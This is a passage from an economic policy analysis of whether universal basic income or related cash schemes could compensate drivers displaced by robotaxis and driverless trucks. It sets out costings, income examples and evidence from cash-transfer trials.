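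The best-designed study is from Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu runs a large robotaxi service. Yu and colleagues collected more than 200,000 daily records of taxi drivers' income and used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in income among drivers exposed to the new competition with the change among other drivers over the same period. Robotaxis reduced drivers' average daily income by 10.9 percent. In a survey, the drivers also reported working longer hours, so their hourly income may have fallen further.

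Even an 11 percent fall is less than half of the 25 percent that long-serving displaced workers lost. But platform drivers pay for their own cars. If a third of a driver's gross income goes to car costs and those costs don't change, an 11 percent fall in gross income reduces the driver's income after car costs by about 16 percent.

These are also early results. In a USC Schaeffer Center survey, only 5 percent of Los Angeles County residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, compared with 28 percent who had used a service with human drivers. Gridwise cites a projection that robotaxis will need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable on a large scale, while rides with human drivers cost about $3.25. Few drivers could make a living at $1 a mile.

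### Debts and lost fallback work

Wage data leave out the debts of owner-operators, truckers who own the truck they drive, many of whom borrow to buy it. An owner-operator might owe $100,000 on a truck worth the same amount. If large carriers switch to driverless trucks and sell thousands of ordinary ones, that truck's price might drop to $60,000. The owner-operator could then sell it and still owe $40,000, nearly three years of the example driver's lost wages. Many New York taxi drivers suffered a similar loss after Uber arrived. They had borrowed heavily to buy medallions, the permits needed to run a cab, and the price of medallions collapsed.

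Only about 156,000 heavy-truck drivers are self-employed, and not all of them have large loans. Local carriers would still buy some of the used trucks. The loss would therefore be severe for some owners but uncommon among truckers overall.

The second missing loss is that of fallback work, which could affect many more people, most of whom are not drivers today. Driving for an app is easy to start, so people often turn to it after losing another job. China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, and economists told Khaleej Times that the work was a last resort in a slowing economy. Fortune (2024) found drivers in Wuhan who had started after losing other jobs. In Singapore, most platform workers are drivers, so automating driving would remove much of the fallback work that apps offer there.

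An American factory worker who loses a job might drive passengers for 30 hours a week while looking for another. At the national average of $24.41 an hour, six months of this would bring in about $19,000 before expenses. If robotaxis had taken those trips, the worker would lose that income without ever having been a displaced driver. Such losses would be more common in a recession, when more people need fallback work and losing a job already costs about twice as much as at other times.

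This is a better argument for a broad cash payment than the truckers' own losses. A program limited to displaced drivers would give the factory worker nothing. Unemployment benefits might cover part of the gap, but not for everyone, and some immigrant drivers may not qualify for any public benefits.

### The example driver's loss over ten years

The example driver loses $14,000 a year, or 24.6 percent of the old $57,000 wage, which is almost exactly the long-term loss that Jacobson and colleagues found. The total loss over ten years depends on whether the driver's pay recovers.

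| What happens to the $14,000 gap | Ten-year loss | Discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| It never narrows | $140,000 | $108,000 |
| It narrows evenly to $7,000 in the tenth year | $105,000 | $83,000 |
| It narrows evenly to $1,400 in the tenth year, then closes | $77,000 | $64,000 |

The middle row fits the evidence best. After five years the driver would still earn about 18 percent less than in the old job, close to the 16 percent gap in Washington. If the gap stayed at $7,000 for the last ten years, the discounted loss over 20 years would be about $117,000, or two years of the old pay. That falls between the 1.4 years of pay that Davis and von Wachter found for layoffs in good times and the 2.8 years they found when unemployment was high. A gap that never narrowed would cost $174,000 over 20 years, which is above that range, and one that closed after ten years would cost less than 1.4 years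 of pay.

For a driver who quickly finds a job at $43,000, the ten-year loss depends most on the recovery assumption, with a difference of $63,000 between the top and bottom rows. Six months without work would add $21,500, before any unemployment benefits. If pay in the old job would have grown by 1 percent a year while pay in the new one stayed flat, the loss would be about $26,000 higher. The new wage could also be lower than $43,000, especially if many displaced truckers compete for the same delivery jobs. Viscelli expected local driving jobs to be worse than the long-haul jobs they replaced. Each $1,000 off the new wage adds $10,000 to the ten-year loss if pay never recovers.

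All of these figures are for drivers who find another job. A driver who never works again loses $570,000 over ten years, and wage insurance would pay that driver nothing. Even if only one driver in ten never worked again and the other nine had the loss shown in the middle row, the average loss would be about $152,000, more than the loss of a driver who finds work but whose pay never recovers.

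## Costing a cash payment and finding who gains and who pays

A UBI of $12,000 a year would cover most of the example driver's $14,000 loss, but it would also go to every other adult. The US had 269.8 million residents aged 18 or over in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years*. Paying all of them would cost $3.24 trillion a year. Paying only the two million truck drivers would cost $24 billion, and paying only the 294,000 whose jobs Viscelli thought were at risk would cost $3.5 billion. For every dollar of a UBI that reached one of those 294,000, about $917 would go to other people.

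### The gross cost

Yang's headline cost estimate for the Freedom Dividend was about $2 trillion. Hartley and Garfinkel (2020), in *Comparing Recent Income Maintenance Proposals*, put it at $2.8 trillion, even though the plan excluded non-citizens and made recipients give up benefits reserved for people on low incomes. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, estimated that giving $12,000 to every adult resident would cost about $3 trillion, or three-quarters of all federal spending in 2017. Leaving out people over 65 would cut that cost by about a fifth.

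The same $12,000 payment to every adult is now a smaller share of the budget, partly because prices have risen while the payment has stayed the same. It would cost $3.24 trillion, or about 44 percent of federal spending, based on a figure from Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who told Semafor in April 2026 that $3.7 trillion would be half. In 2017, $12,000 nearly reached the poverty line for an adult living alone, which was $12,752. By 2024 that line was $15,940, and paying every adult $16,000 would cost $4.3 trillion.

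Hoynes and Rothstein calculate that abolishing the major income-support programs other than Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid would cover only about a fifth of the UBI's cost. Yang's 10 percent value-added tax could not cover the rest. To raise $3.24 trillion at that rate, the government would need to tax $32 trillion of spending, which is more than the roughly $29 trillion the whole US economy produced in 2024. A UBI of this size therefore needs a much higher value-added tax, a large increase in income taxes, or both.

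### What the driver keeps after tax

The $3.24 trillion is a gross cost, meaning all the money paid out. Many recipients would return some or all of their payment through the taxes that fund it. The net cost subtracts the amount they return.

Suppose the government funds a $12,000 UBI by adding a 25 percent tax on all earnings to existing taxes, which this example ignores. Before displacement, the driver earns $57,000, pays $14,250 in new tax and receives $12,000, for a net income of $54,750. After displacement, the driver earns $43,000 and pays $10,750, for a net income of $44,250. Displacement therefore reduces the driver's earnings by $14,000 but net income by $10,500.

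The worker receives the $12,000 both before and after losing the job, so it does not reduce the drop in income. The drop is $3,500 smaller only because the worker's tax bill falls by 25 percent of the lost earnings. It would be smaller by the same amount if the government spent the tax revenue on highways.

Under the policy, the driver is $2,250 a year worse off than without it while working at the old wage, and $1,250 a year better off after displacement. Someone who earns *E* gains $12,000 − 0.25*E*, which reaches zero at $48,000. The example driver happens to earn more than that before displacement and less afterward, rather like someone who pays insurance premiums for years and then makes a small claim.

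In the middle ten-year estimate, where the wage gap narrows to $7,000, the tax would offset $26,250 of the $105,000 loss. A driver who never worked again would go from $54,750 a year to $12,000, but would have no income without the UBI. This driver would gain more from the UBI than one who found another job.

A UBI already in place would give drivers little extra help when they lost their jobs. If annual earnings fell from $57,000 to $43,000 for all 294,000 at-risk drivers, together they would pay about $1 billion a year less in tax, and their UBI payments would not change. That tax reduction is less than a third of the $3.5 billion it would cost to send each of them $12,000 only after displacement.

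As supporters of a UBI often point out, its gross cost can be misleading because much of the money returns to the government through taxes. Based on 2024 household incomes, a payment of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child would cost $4.86 trillion gross but only about $784 billion net, or 2.7 percent of GDP. The net figure assumes a 50 percent surtax on each household's other income until the tax has recovered the whole payment.

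A single adult would break even at an income of $32,000. The example driver earns more than that both before and after displacement, so the surtax would cancel the whole payment in both cases. A driver with one child would break even at $48,000 and would gain $2,500 a year after displacement. People above the break-even point, including most truckers, would most likely pay the $784 billion. The net cost is low partly because people like the example driver gain nothing.

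The gross cost matters too, because it determines how much tax the government must collect. To raise $3.24 trillion, a 25 percent tax would have to cover about $13 trillion of earnings, roughly the country's total wage bill. Nearly every worker, including the many whose net gain or loss was small, would pay 25 cents more tax on each extra dollar earned.

### Payments that shrink as earnings rise

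A negative income tax avoids sending money to people who will pay it all back. The $12,000 version described earlier, which stops at earnings of $24,000, would give the example driver nothing. If the payment shrank by 25 cents instead of 50 for each dollar earned, it would stop at earnings of $48,000, and the driver would get $1,250 after displacement.

When Cogan and Heil, of the Hoover Institution, cut the reduction rate to 25 percent in their model of an income-tested payment, the payment reached many more workers. All of them would lose 25 cents of it for each extra dollar they earned. A lower rate therefore helps displaced truckers, but only by enlarging the whole program.

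Hartley and Garfinkel studied a smaller scheme of this kind, the BOOST Act, which Representative Rashida Tlaib proposed in 2019. It would pay a single adult up to $3,000 a year. The payment would start to shrink at earnings of $30,000 and reach zero at $50,000. If it shrinks at a constant rate, the example driver would get $1,050 a year after displacement.

| Scheme | Net gain at $57,000 | Net gain at $43,000 | Reduction in the $14,000 loss |
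|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 UBI with a 25% tax on all earnings | −$2,250 | $1,250 | $3,500 |
| $12,000 negative income tax, shrinking by 50% of earnings | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $12,000 negative income tax, shrinking by 25% of earnings | $0 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| BOOST Act, single adult | $0 | $1,050 | $1,050 |

The last three rows leave out the taxes needed to fund the schemes, so they make those schemes look slightly better than they are. The choice of tax can also erase the difference between a UBI and a negative income tax. Hoynes and Rothstein point out that a negative income tax is equivalent to a UBI with a flat tax if people above the break-even point keep paying at the same rate. If the 25 percent rate in the third row continued above $48,000, the driver would pay $2,250 at the old wage, and the third row would match the first.

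A means-tested guaranteed income could also pay a fixed sum to everyone below an income limit. With a limit of $50,000, the example driver would get the full $12,000 after displacement and nothing before, so the loss would shrink to $2,000. No other version of cash does as well for this driver. But a worker whose pay rose from $49,000 to $51,000 would lose the whole $12,000, which is why most designs reduce the payment gradually. A limit aimed at poor households would also be well below the driver's new wage of $43,000, so the driver would get nothing. And if officials used last year's tax return, they would count the old $57,000 wage and pay nothing in the first year, when the driver might have no job.

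Means-tested schemes cost much less than a UBI, and it would take an enormous loss of jobs to make the costs similar. Some critics say these schemes are cheaper only while unemployment is low. Their cost does rise as people lose their earnings and qualify, and if nobody worked, a guaranteed income would cost as much as a UBI of the same size. But each worker whose earnings fall from more than $24,000 to zero adds $12,000 to the cost of the negative income tax in the second row. If this happened to 6 percent of a labor force of 170 million, the cost would rise by about $122 billion a year, less than 4 percent of the gross cost of the UBI.

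A UBI would also be harder to fund in those circumstances. Its gross cost would stay the same, but a 25 percent earnings tax would raise $145 billion less if those 10.2 million people had each earned $57,000. Switzerland's government faced this problem when it costed a UBI of 2,500 francs a month, which voters rejected in 2016. It expected 128 billion of the 208 billion francs needed each year to come from earnings.

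Profits from automation would not automatically close the funding gap. Capital is generally taxed less than labor, so a shift of income from workers to owners could reduce federal revenue, according to a Yale Budget Lab analysis reported by Fortune (2026). If automation reduces wage income, neither a UBI nor a guaranteed income can rely on taxing it.

### One occupation or many

A universal payment is a poor way to compensate for losses in a single occupation. The 294,000 at-risk drivers are about 0.1 percent of American adults, and even if all 4.85 million U.S. driving jobs disappeared, fewer than 2 percent of adults would lose their jobs. In Texas, where Aurora's driverless trucks began work, giving $12,000 to every adult would cost $289 billion a year, about 80 times the cost of paying the same amount to all 294,000 at-risk drivers nationwide.

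Advocates usually reply that driving is only the most visible case. Martin Ford, who has written several books on automation, argues in *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs* (In These Times, 2026) that AI will disrupt virtually every industry and profession. If so, giving each displaced occupation its own program would soon require hundreds of programs, and a payment to everybody would be simpler. But as with Yang's version of this reply, the case for payments then depends on the whole labor market rather than on driving alone.

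The evidence from late 2026 does not show mass displacement of workers. According to HRD America, unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, down from the 4.3 percent Bourne cited to Semafor in April. Bourne also cited research by the AI company Anthropic that found no rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI.

The signs of weaker hiring so far do not amount to the broad, lasting loss of work that would justify paying everyone. The Anthropic research found slower hiring of younger workers, and in November hiring across the economy stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, but one weak month has many possible causes. Unemployment figures can also miss displaced workers, because they leave out people who have stopped looking for work.

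In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider a UBI only in the most severe of their four scenarios, where unemployment rises by two percentage points, labor-force participation falls by four, and the lost jobs never return. In a milder scenario, AI eliminates many jobs but new ones appear. Unemployment is one point higher than otherwise, participation is one point lower, and about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any time. The policies they consider for that scenario are better unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training. They give no probabilities for any of the scenarios.

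In the severe scenario, GDP after three decades is also 35 percent higher than it would have been without the extra effects of AI. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of households, and Dynan and colleagues assume it is taxed at an average rate of 15 percent. That would raise revenue worth about 5 percent of what GDP would otherwise have been. A $12,000 UBI costs about 11 percent of GDP today, so even this much growth would not pay for it without higher taxes.

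Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told Semafor that the government should prepare an "AI Dividend" now, with payments that start automatically when economic conditions reach set triggers. This is a sensible way to insure against a large shock without spending trillions on one that may never come. But it would probably do nothing for truckers if they were the main group to lose their jobs. If all 294,000 became unemployed at once, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

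Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, prefers policies that would be worth having even if automation is slow. In *Three Big Ideas for a Future of Less Work* (2019), she recommends universal health care and higher education, and income support for the poor, instead of a UBI.

### Who the drivers are

The same payment would affect truckers and platform drivers differently because the two groups differ in who they are and where they live. Truckers are mostly middle-aged men, as Yang emphasized. Black and Hispanic workers make up a larger share of truckers than of the whole workforce, though most truckers are US-born. Truckers live all over the country, many in rural areas. A flat national payment would be worth more to rural truckers than to city drivers, because $12,000 covers many more months of rent in a small town than in Los Angeles.

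Platform drivers are concentrated in large cities, where robotaxis operate. Their ages vary more, partly because people can take up the work between jobs or after retiring. More of them are immigrants, as is also true of taxi drivers in other countries. The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026) describes a bleak outlook for London's nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, after self-driving taxis arrived there in September.

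Citizenship therefore matters most for platform drivers. Yang's dividend would have gone only to citizens, but everyone would have paid the value-added tax. A non-citizen who earned $43,000 and spent all of it would lose about $3,900 a year in purchasing power if prices rose by the full 10 percent, and would receive no dividend. The government could avoid this by paying all legal residents. The Census Bureau's population count includes non-citizens, so the $3.24 trillion already covers them. Excluding them would save money but leave out many of the drivers robotaxis are already affecting.

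For platform drivers who qualify, a UBI has an advantage over aid that requires proof of a layoff. If a driver's earnings fell from $40,000 to $36,000, the UBI and its 25 percent tax would reduce the loss from $4,000 to $3,000 without the driver having to file a claim. A negative income tax could do the same, but someone would have to track the driver's changing income.

### Well-paid drivers and a flat payment

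A flat payment replaces a smaller share of a higher wage. The $12,000 annual UBI is 21 percent of the example driver's old pay and about 17 percent of the $69,000 that less-than-truckload drivers averaged in Viscelli's report. Unemployment insurance generally pays about half the old wage for 26 weeks. Without a cap, the example driver would get $14,250 from it in six months, more than a UBI would pay in a year, but states cap these benefits, and some caps are low.

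The driver may lose health insurance along with the job. Employers are the largest source of coverage for Americans under 65, according to the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income. A 55-year-old who had to buy a policy without subsidies could spend much of the $12,000 on it. Estlund's universal health care would remove that expense for everyone, including truckers who keep their jobs.

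Unemployment insurance ends after half a year, while the wage loss after a layoff can last for decades. It also misses many people, and the Economic Security Project warns that most unemployed workers may not apply. A UBI would reach them automatically and would continue if their next job ended too.

The UBI would also do much more for some households than for the single driver in the example. It is least useful to a well-paid driver who lives alone. If the driver instead has a spouse with no earnings, the couple receives $24,000. Under the 25 percent tax, their income falls from $66,750 to $56,250 when the driver loses the job. The drop is still $10,500, but they end up with almost as much as the $57,000 they would have had with the old job and no UBI.

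### When a UBI replaces other benefits

Poor families could lose money if a UBI replaced the benefits they already receive. Robert Greenstein makes this argument in *Universal Basic Income May Sound Attractive*, published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that works on poverty. If the government took money that now goes to the poorest fifth or two-fifths of people and divided it among everyone, most of it would go to people with higher incomes. He cites a calculation by Ed Dolan, an economist who favors a UBI, that abolishing all means-tested programs except health care would pay for only $1,582 per person a year. Savings on bureaucracy would add little, because administration takes 1 to 9 percent of the money in the major programs.

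Replacing existing benefits other than health insurance with equal payments would take money from elderly and disabled people and give it mainly to working-age adults without children. Hoynes and Rothstein calculated these benefits per person, adjusting for family size. Households with an elderly member received about $12,600, and those with a disabled member received $8,000. Working-age households with children received $2,200, and those with neither children nor a disabled member received $500.

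Many displaced truckers would gain. A 49-year-old driver whose children have left home currently gets very little help beyond unemployment insurance, and cash could fill that gap in the American safety net. But it would be strange to compensate a driver who can still earn $43,000 by taking money from people who are too old or disabled to work.

Yang tried to avoid the problem by letting people choose between the dividend and their existing benefits, but this choice would not protect everyone from the value-added tax. A parent who earns $12,000 and gets $10,000 in benefits has $22,000. Switching to the dividend would raise that to $24,000, but if prices rose by 10 percent, this would buy only what about $21,800 buys now. If the benefits did not rise with prices, keeping them would leave the parent even worse off.

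Hartley and Garfinkel found the same pattern when they simulated Yang's plan. They assumed that each family would choose the larger payment and that a 10 percent value-added tax and a carbon tax would fund part of the dividend. Overall poverty fell to between 7 and 8 percent, but the share of children in deep poverty, with family resources below half the poverty line, increased. A proposed $91 billion child allowance reduced child poverty more than Yang's $2.8 trillion plan.

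A UBI that included children and kept existing benefits would avoid most of the damage, but it would cost considerably more. Paying children the full amount too would raise the gross cost to $4.1 trillion.

### Taxes on spending and the gains from automation

A value-added tax also takes a larger share of income from poor people than from richer people, because poor people spend nearly all of their money while richer people save some of theirs. But the tax and the payment together leave most people better off. At a rate of 10 percent, someone would have to buy $120,000 worth of goods and services a year before the tax exceeded the $12,000 payment. In Hartley and Garfinkel's simulation, only the richest 10 to 30 percent of families paid more on average than they received.

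A value-added tax protects the example driver less than an earnings tax does. If the driver spends everything and prices rise by 10 percent, the old wage plus the UBI would buy what $62,700 buys now, and the new wage plus the UBI would buy what $50,000 buys now. The drop is $12,700, compared with $10,500 under the earnings tax. The driver could buy more at either wage than under the earnings tax, but only because a 10 percent value-added tax would not raise enough to fund the payment, and other taxes would have to make up the difference.

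However, unlike an earnings tax, a value-added tax reaches people who live on profits, because they pay it when they spend. Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments could exempt a moderate amount of consumption so that the tax fell mainly on people with a lot of capital. That would suit an economy where automation had moved income from workers to owners, although unspent fortunes would remain untaxed.

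Supporters and opponents of a UBI also disagree about how much it would reduce inequality. Kearney and Mogstad (2019), in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges*, argue that it would be extremely expensive and do very little about inequality or social mobility. Hartley and Garfinkel found that Yang's plan would reduce inequality more than the BOOST Act. But it would cost seven times as much and reduce overall poverty by a similar amount. Universal payments can reduce inequality if the taxes that fund them fall on the rich, but they are an expensive way to help the poor.

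The gains from driverless vehicles will also be widely shared if competition forces companies to lower their prices. Morgan Stanley estimates that automated freight would save $168 billion a year, which is about $620 for each American adult. Passengers, especially those who cannot drive because of age or disability, could save much more if robotaxi fares fell to $1 a mile. If competition is weak, vehicle owners will keep most of the savings as profit.

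Displaced drivers would also benefit from cheaper goods, but saving $620 would offset little of a $14,000 loss. The freight savings would cover only about 5 percent of the gross cost of a UBI, but they are nearly 50 times the cost of paying $12,000 a year to all 294,000 at-risk drivers.

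## Reading the evidence from cash trials

A driver who receives $12,000 a year might work less, so the money would replace less than $12,000 of the lost income. The driver might also use it to hold out for a better job, take a course, see a doctor or pay off debts. Researchers can measure these effects by giving cash to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who don't get it. To show how cash would affect truckers, a trial would ideally enroll middle-aged workers without degrees who had recently lost long-held jobs. No trial has enrolled a group like that, so the differences between the participants and truckers matter as much as the results.

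### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch ran the most detailed American trial, with some of the funding from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago received $1,000 a month. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month, which helped keep them answering surveys. Near the end of the trial, 96 percent of all participants still responded.

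Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the cash reduced recipients' other income by about $1,800 a year, or 5 percent, and the share who were employed by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week on average and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their partners reduced their hours by about as much. For every dollar of cash, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents.

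The 4.1-point figure combines surveys, in which employment fell by 2.3 points, with state payroll records, in which it fell by 6.6. Payroll records leave out contractors and people who drive for apps, but there was no sign in the surveys that recipients were moving into that kind of work. The true effect is probably larger than the survey figure alone.

Vivalt and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in recipients' jobs on 35 measures of quality. They can rule out an average gain of more than 58 cents an hour, or about $1,200 over a full-time year, which is less than a tenth of the example driver's $14,000 loss. That average covers everyone in work, though, so the few who had just lost a job could have gained more. Recipients were more likely than the control group to have applied for work recently, but they sent fewer applications, and their average spell without a job lasted 8.6 months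 instead of 7.8.

Recipients also did not earn significantly more degrees. Those in their twenties may have studied a little more and older ones a little less, but neither difference is clear. These results weaken the case that a 49-year-old trucker would use unrestricted cash to retrain. Recipients were slightly more likely to move to a different labor market, with a rate 1.8 percentage points above the control group's 12 percent. For a rural trucker, such a move could matter more than a course.

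Stress, mental health and food security improved in the first year, then returned to the control group's level. Physical health did not improve. Recipients spent nearly all the money as it arrived, mostly on everyday goods and services.

The participants were also unlike truckers. Everyone was between 21 and 40 at the start, two-thirds were women, and 42 percent had no job. Average household income before the trial was about $29,900, roughly half of what the example driver earned alone. The subgroup results leave it unclear how a trucker would respond. Older participants hardly changed how much they worked, which suggests a small effect. But people without a degree and people with higher incomes cut back more than others, and most truckers fit those descriptions too.

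### Germany, Finland and the 1970s

Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024. According to DW, they were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and organizers drew them from more than two million applicants. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people worked or how often they changed jobs. Slightly more recipients enrolled in training or education. A small shift toward part-time work could be due to chance.

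The trial was too small to contradict the American result. If nine in ten recipients would have been working anyway, chance alone could move that share by about five percentage points in either direction in a simple comparison, so an effect as large as the American one could easily go unnoticed. The trial is better evidence against a mass withdrawal from work, which many people had feared. WU Vienna, which helped run the study, reports that both the public and academic experts had expected a much larger effect.

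*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) also reports significant improvements in the German recipients' mental health and life satisfaction. Recipients gave nearly 8 percent of the money to charities or to family and friends.

Finland's trial is closer to the drivers' situation in one way, because all 2,000 participants were unemployed when it began. In 2017 and 2018 they received €560 a month in place of a basic unemployment benefit of about the same size. They kept the money if they found work, so taking a job paid considerably better than before. Employment still hardly changed in the first year, and in the second, recipients worked only about six days more than the comparison group. The government tightened its unemployment benefit rules at the start of the second year, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the cash.

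The Finnish trial enrolled only people on the basic unemployment benefit. Finns who lose a steady job usually receive a larger benefit first, linked to their old earnings, so a trucker laid off after twenty years would probably not have qualified for the trial until much later, if at all.

Between 1968 and 1980, the US government ran four experiments with a negative income tax. Husbands cut their hours by roughly 5 percent, and wives by considerably more. But Vivalt and colleagues list serious faults, including errors in assigning people to groups, uneven dropout and misreported income. Participants received more if they reported earning less, so some of the apparent fall in work may have been underreporting. Early analyses also suggested that the payments broke up marriages, but this effect did not appear in the OpenResearch trial.

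### Why the effects on work differ

The trials' results differ partly because they enrolled different people. The Finnish participants were unemployed, so cash could reduce their employment only by slowing their search for work. Most of the German participants had jobs they could have quit.

The effect of a cash payment on work also depends on its rules. Any extra income makes it easier to afford working less. A payment that shrinks as earnings rise, as in the 1970s experiments, also reduces what people gain from each hour of work. The Finnish payment increased the gain from taking a job, because people kept money they would otherwise have lost when they started work, and it added almost nothing to their income if they stayed unemployed. In the OpenResearch trial, people received the cash on top of wages and most existing benefits, so the trial measured almost only the effect of extra income.

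Cash seems to have one advantage over ordinary unemployment insurance, which is that it lengthens unemployment less. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that a typical participant might have received about $200 a week in unemployment benefits, close to the weekly value of the cash. Past studies imply that benefits of that size lengthen unemployment by much more than the cash did. This is probably because benefits stop when a worker finds a job, whereas the cash continued.

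The effect on work also depends on how long people expect the money to last. Few workers would give up a career for a payment that ends in three years. In the OpenResearch trial, the fall in work grew over time, then seemed to narrow as the end approached and recipients looked harder for jobs. People might respond more strongly to a payment for life. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) cites research on American lottery winners, who earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. Lottery winners are not typical workers, but their money lasts much longer than trial payments.

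The effect of cash on work may also depend on where people live. The OpenResearch payments reduced work more in Texas than in Illinois. Texas has a lower cost of living and less generous public benefits, and it had faster job growth during the trial, so recipients there may have felt safer leaving a job. With only two sites, nobody can tell which of these differences was responsible.

None of these trials raised taxes to pay for the cash. About 140,000 private donors funded the German trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. Under a UBI with a 25 percent earnings tax, the example driver would gain only $1,250 a year after displacement. Such a small gain would give the driver little reason to work less, but the tax would also discourage work by reducing what the driver keeps from extra earnings. Trial participants gained almost ten times as much and faced no such tax,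 so the trials could overstate or understate how much a UBI would reduce drivers' work.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, since 1982. Unlike the trials, it is permanent and reaches whole communities. It is also small, at $1,606 in 2019, or about 13 percent of the $12,000 that Yang proposed. The money comes from a fund built on oil revenue, so residents pay no extra tax for it.

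Studies differ on how much extra income affects work. Corinth and Mayhew describe two. One finds an effect of around zero. The other implies that a 10 percent increase in income reduces work by about 1.5 percent, and slightly more among married women. At that rate, adding $12,000 to the example driver's $43,000 would reduce the driver's work by about 4 percent, which is close to the OpenResearch result.

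Both could be right about how individuals respond. When a whole state receives cash at once, people spend it in local shops and restaurants, which may then hire more staff. That hiring could make up for jobs that other people leave. Trials that pay a few hundred people scattered across a city cannot detect this effect, which Santens hoped for in towns that depend on truckers. But a dividend of $1,606 is too small to show whether a much larger payment could sustain those towns once the truckers were gone.

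### Less work or more choice

Advocates on both sides describe the American pilots with more confidence than the evidence allows. The Foundation for Government Accountability's *Guaranteed Failure* says that guaranteed income reduces work without improving health, and that states should ban it. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 pilots, reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60 percent of programs, and concludes that cash strengthens employment.

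Corinth and Mayhew, of the American Enterprise Institute, show how the same body of research can support both claims. They found 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, 30 of which assigned the cash at random and published results on employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in those 30, but individual results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. Half of the pilots had at most 151 recipients, and in a typical pilot more than a third of participants dropped out. In the four largest, which included most of the recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

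The Economic Security Project counts how many programs had good results, which gives a pilot with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000. Some of the programs it reviewed had no randomly chosen comparison group, and many of the pilots ran while employment was recovering from the pandemic, when participants would often have found work anyway. The larger trials are more reliable, but the biggest, in Los Angeles, lost 55 percent of its original sample.

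Cash therefore probably does reduce work somewhat, as critics say, but that doesn't make the whole idea a failure. With an effect of 4.1 points, about one recipient in 25 was out of work because of the cash. The lost work also reduced tax revenue, but by an amount a program could easily absorb. Vivalt and colleagues estimate the loss at about 4 cents for each dollar paid out, and the German researchers estimate it at about 7.5 cents.

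A more serious problem for supporters is that the lasting gains are small. If cash led to better jobs or new skills, it would make up for some of a displaced driver's loss, and the government could eventually stop paying. The best evidence suggests that it mostly does neither. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, a summary of the pilots written for the Jain Family Institute, also tries to explain a "lack of downstream effects," where downstream effects are benefits beyond the money itself.

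Supporters can reply that the money is valuable in itself. Vivalt and colleagues argue that when people give up pay for free time, they show how much they value that time. A 62-year-old trucker with a bad back might reasonably prefer three days of delivery work a week to five. That is a real benefit, but it is a case for making displacement easier to live with, and a 45-year-old driver who needs to earn for another twenty years would get less from it.

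A second reply is that averages over several years obscure what cash does in an emergency. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* cites young people leaving foster care in New York City, whose homelessness rate fell from 13 percent to 1 percent within a year of receiving cash. Some of them might have found housing without the money. But losing a job is also an emergency, and mental health in the OpenResearch trial did improve at first. If displaced drivers responded the same way, payments would do the most good in the first year, which favors a temporary payment after a layoff over a permanent one.

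### New trials for displaced and gig workers

In March 2026 two American nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, began paying workers who had lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. Their "AI Dividend" gives 25 to 50 people $1,000 a month for a year, according to an article quoted by BIEN (2026), an international basic income network. BIEN objects that the program does not meet the network's definition of a basic income. The initial funding of $300,000 would cover 25 people, and the organizers hope to distribute $3 million during 2026 by persuading AI companies to contribute.

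In *Laid Off by AI?*, de Boer reports that the program is for workers such as call-center staff, copywriters and journalists, so drivers are not its main target. According to Moneywise, it combines the cash with help learning new skills, which would make it hard to tell which of the two had helped. The program can give organizers practice in finding and paying displaced workers, but it has too few participants to reliably detect a change in employment of the size OpenResearch found.

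A pilot in Ann Arbor, Michigan, is more relevant to platform drivers because it included gig workers. It made its last payments in December 2025, and researchers expected to publish full results by the end of 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*. Participants said the program gave them a sense of dignity and did not shame them for needing money. That counts in favor of cash without means tests or case managers, but these workers were not losing fares to robotaxis.

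### The trial nobody has run

Nobody has tested long-term payments to mid-career workers whose whole occupation is shrinking. In the existing trials, recipients who wanted to go back to the same kind of work usually could, but a laid-off long-haul trucker might compete with thousands of others for the same local jobs. Cash might then reduce total employment less than the trials suggest, because when one driver takes longer to accept a delivery job, another can fill it. The payments might also help recipients less, since having more time to search is less useful when the jobs no longer exist. Corinth and Mayhew similarly warn about applying the pilots' results to an economy that AI has already transformed.

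A suitable trial would randomize places as well as people. Suppose researchers chose 40 freight regions where driverless trucks were taking over routes. They would offer $1,000 a month for ten years to most displaced drivers in ten regions, and to only a quarter of them in another ten. Drivers in ten more regions would get retraining worth the same amount, and those in the last ten would get only existing help. If drivers who received no cash found work faster where most of their competitors received it, that would show that the payments affected the local job market. Sales and payrolls at diners, motels and truck stops would show whether the cash protected other businesses.

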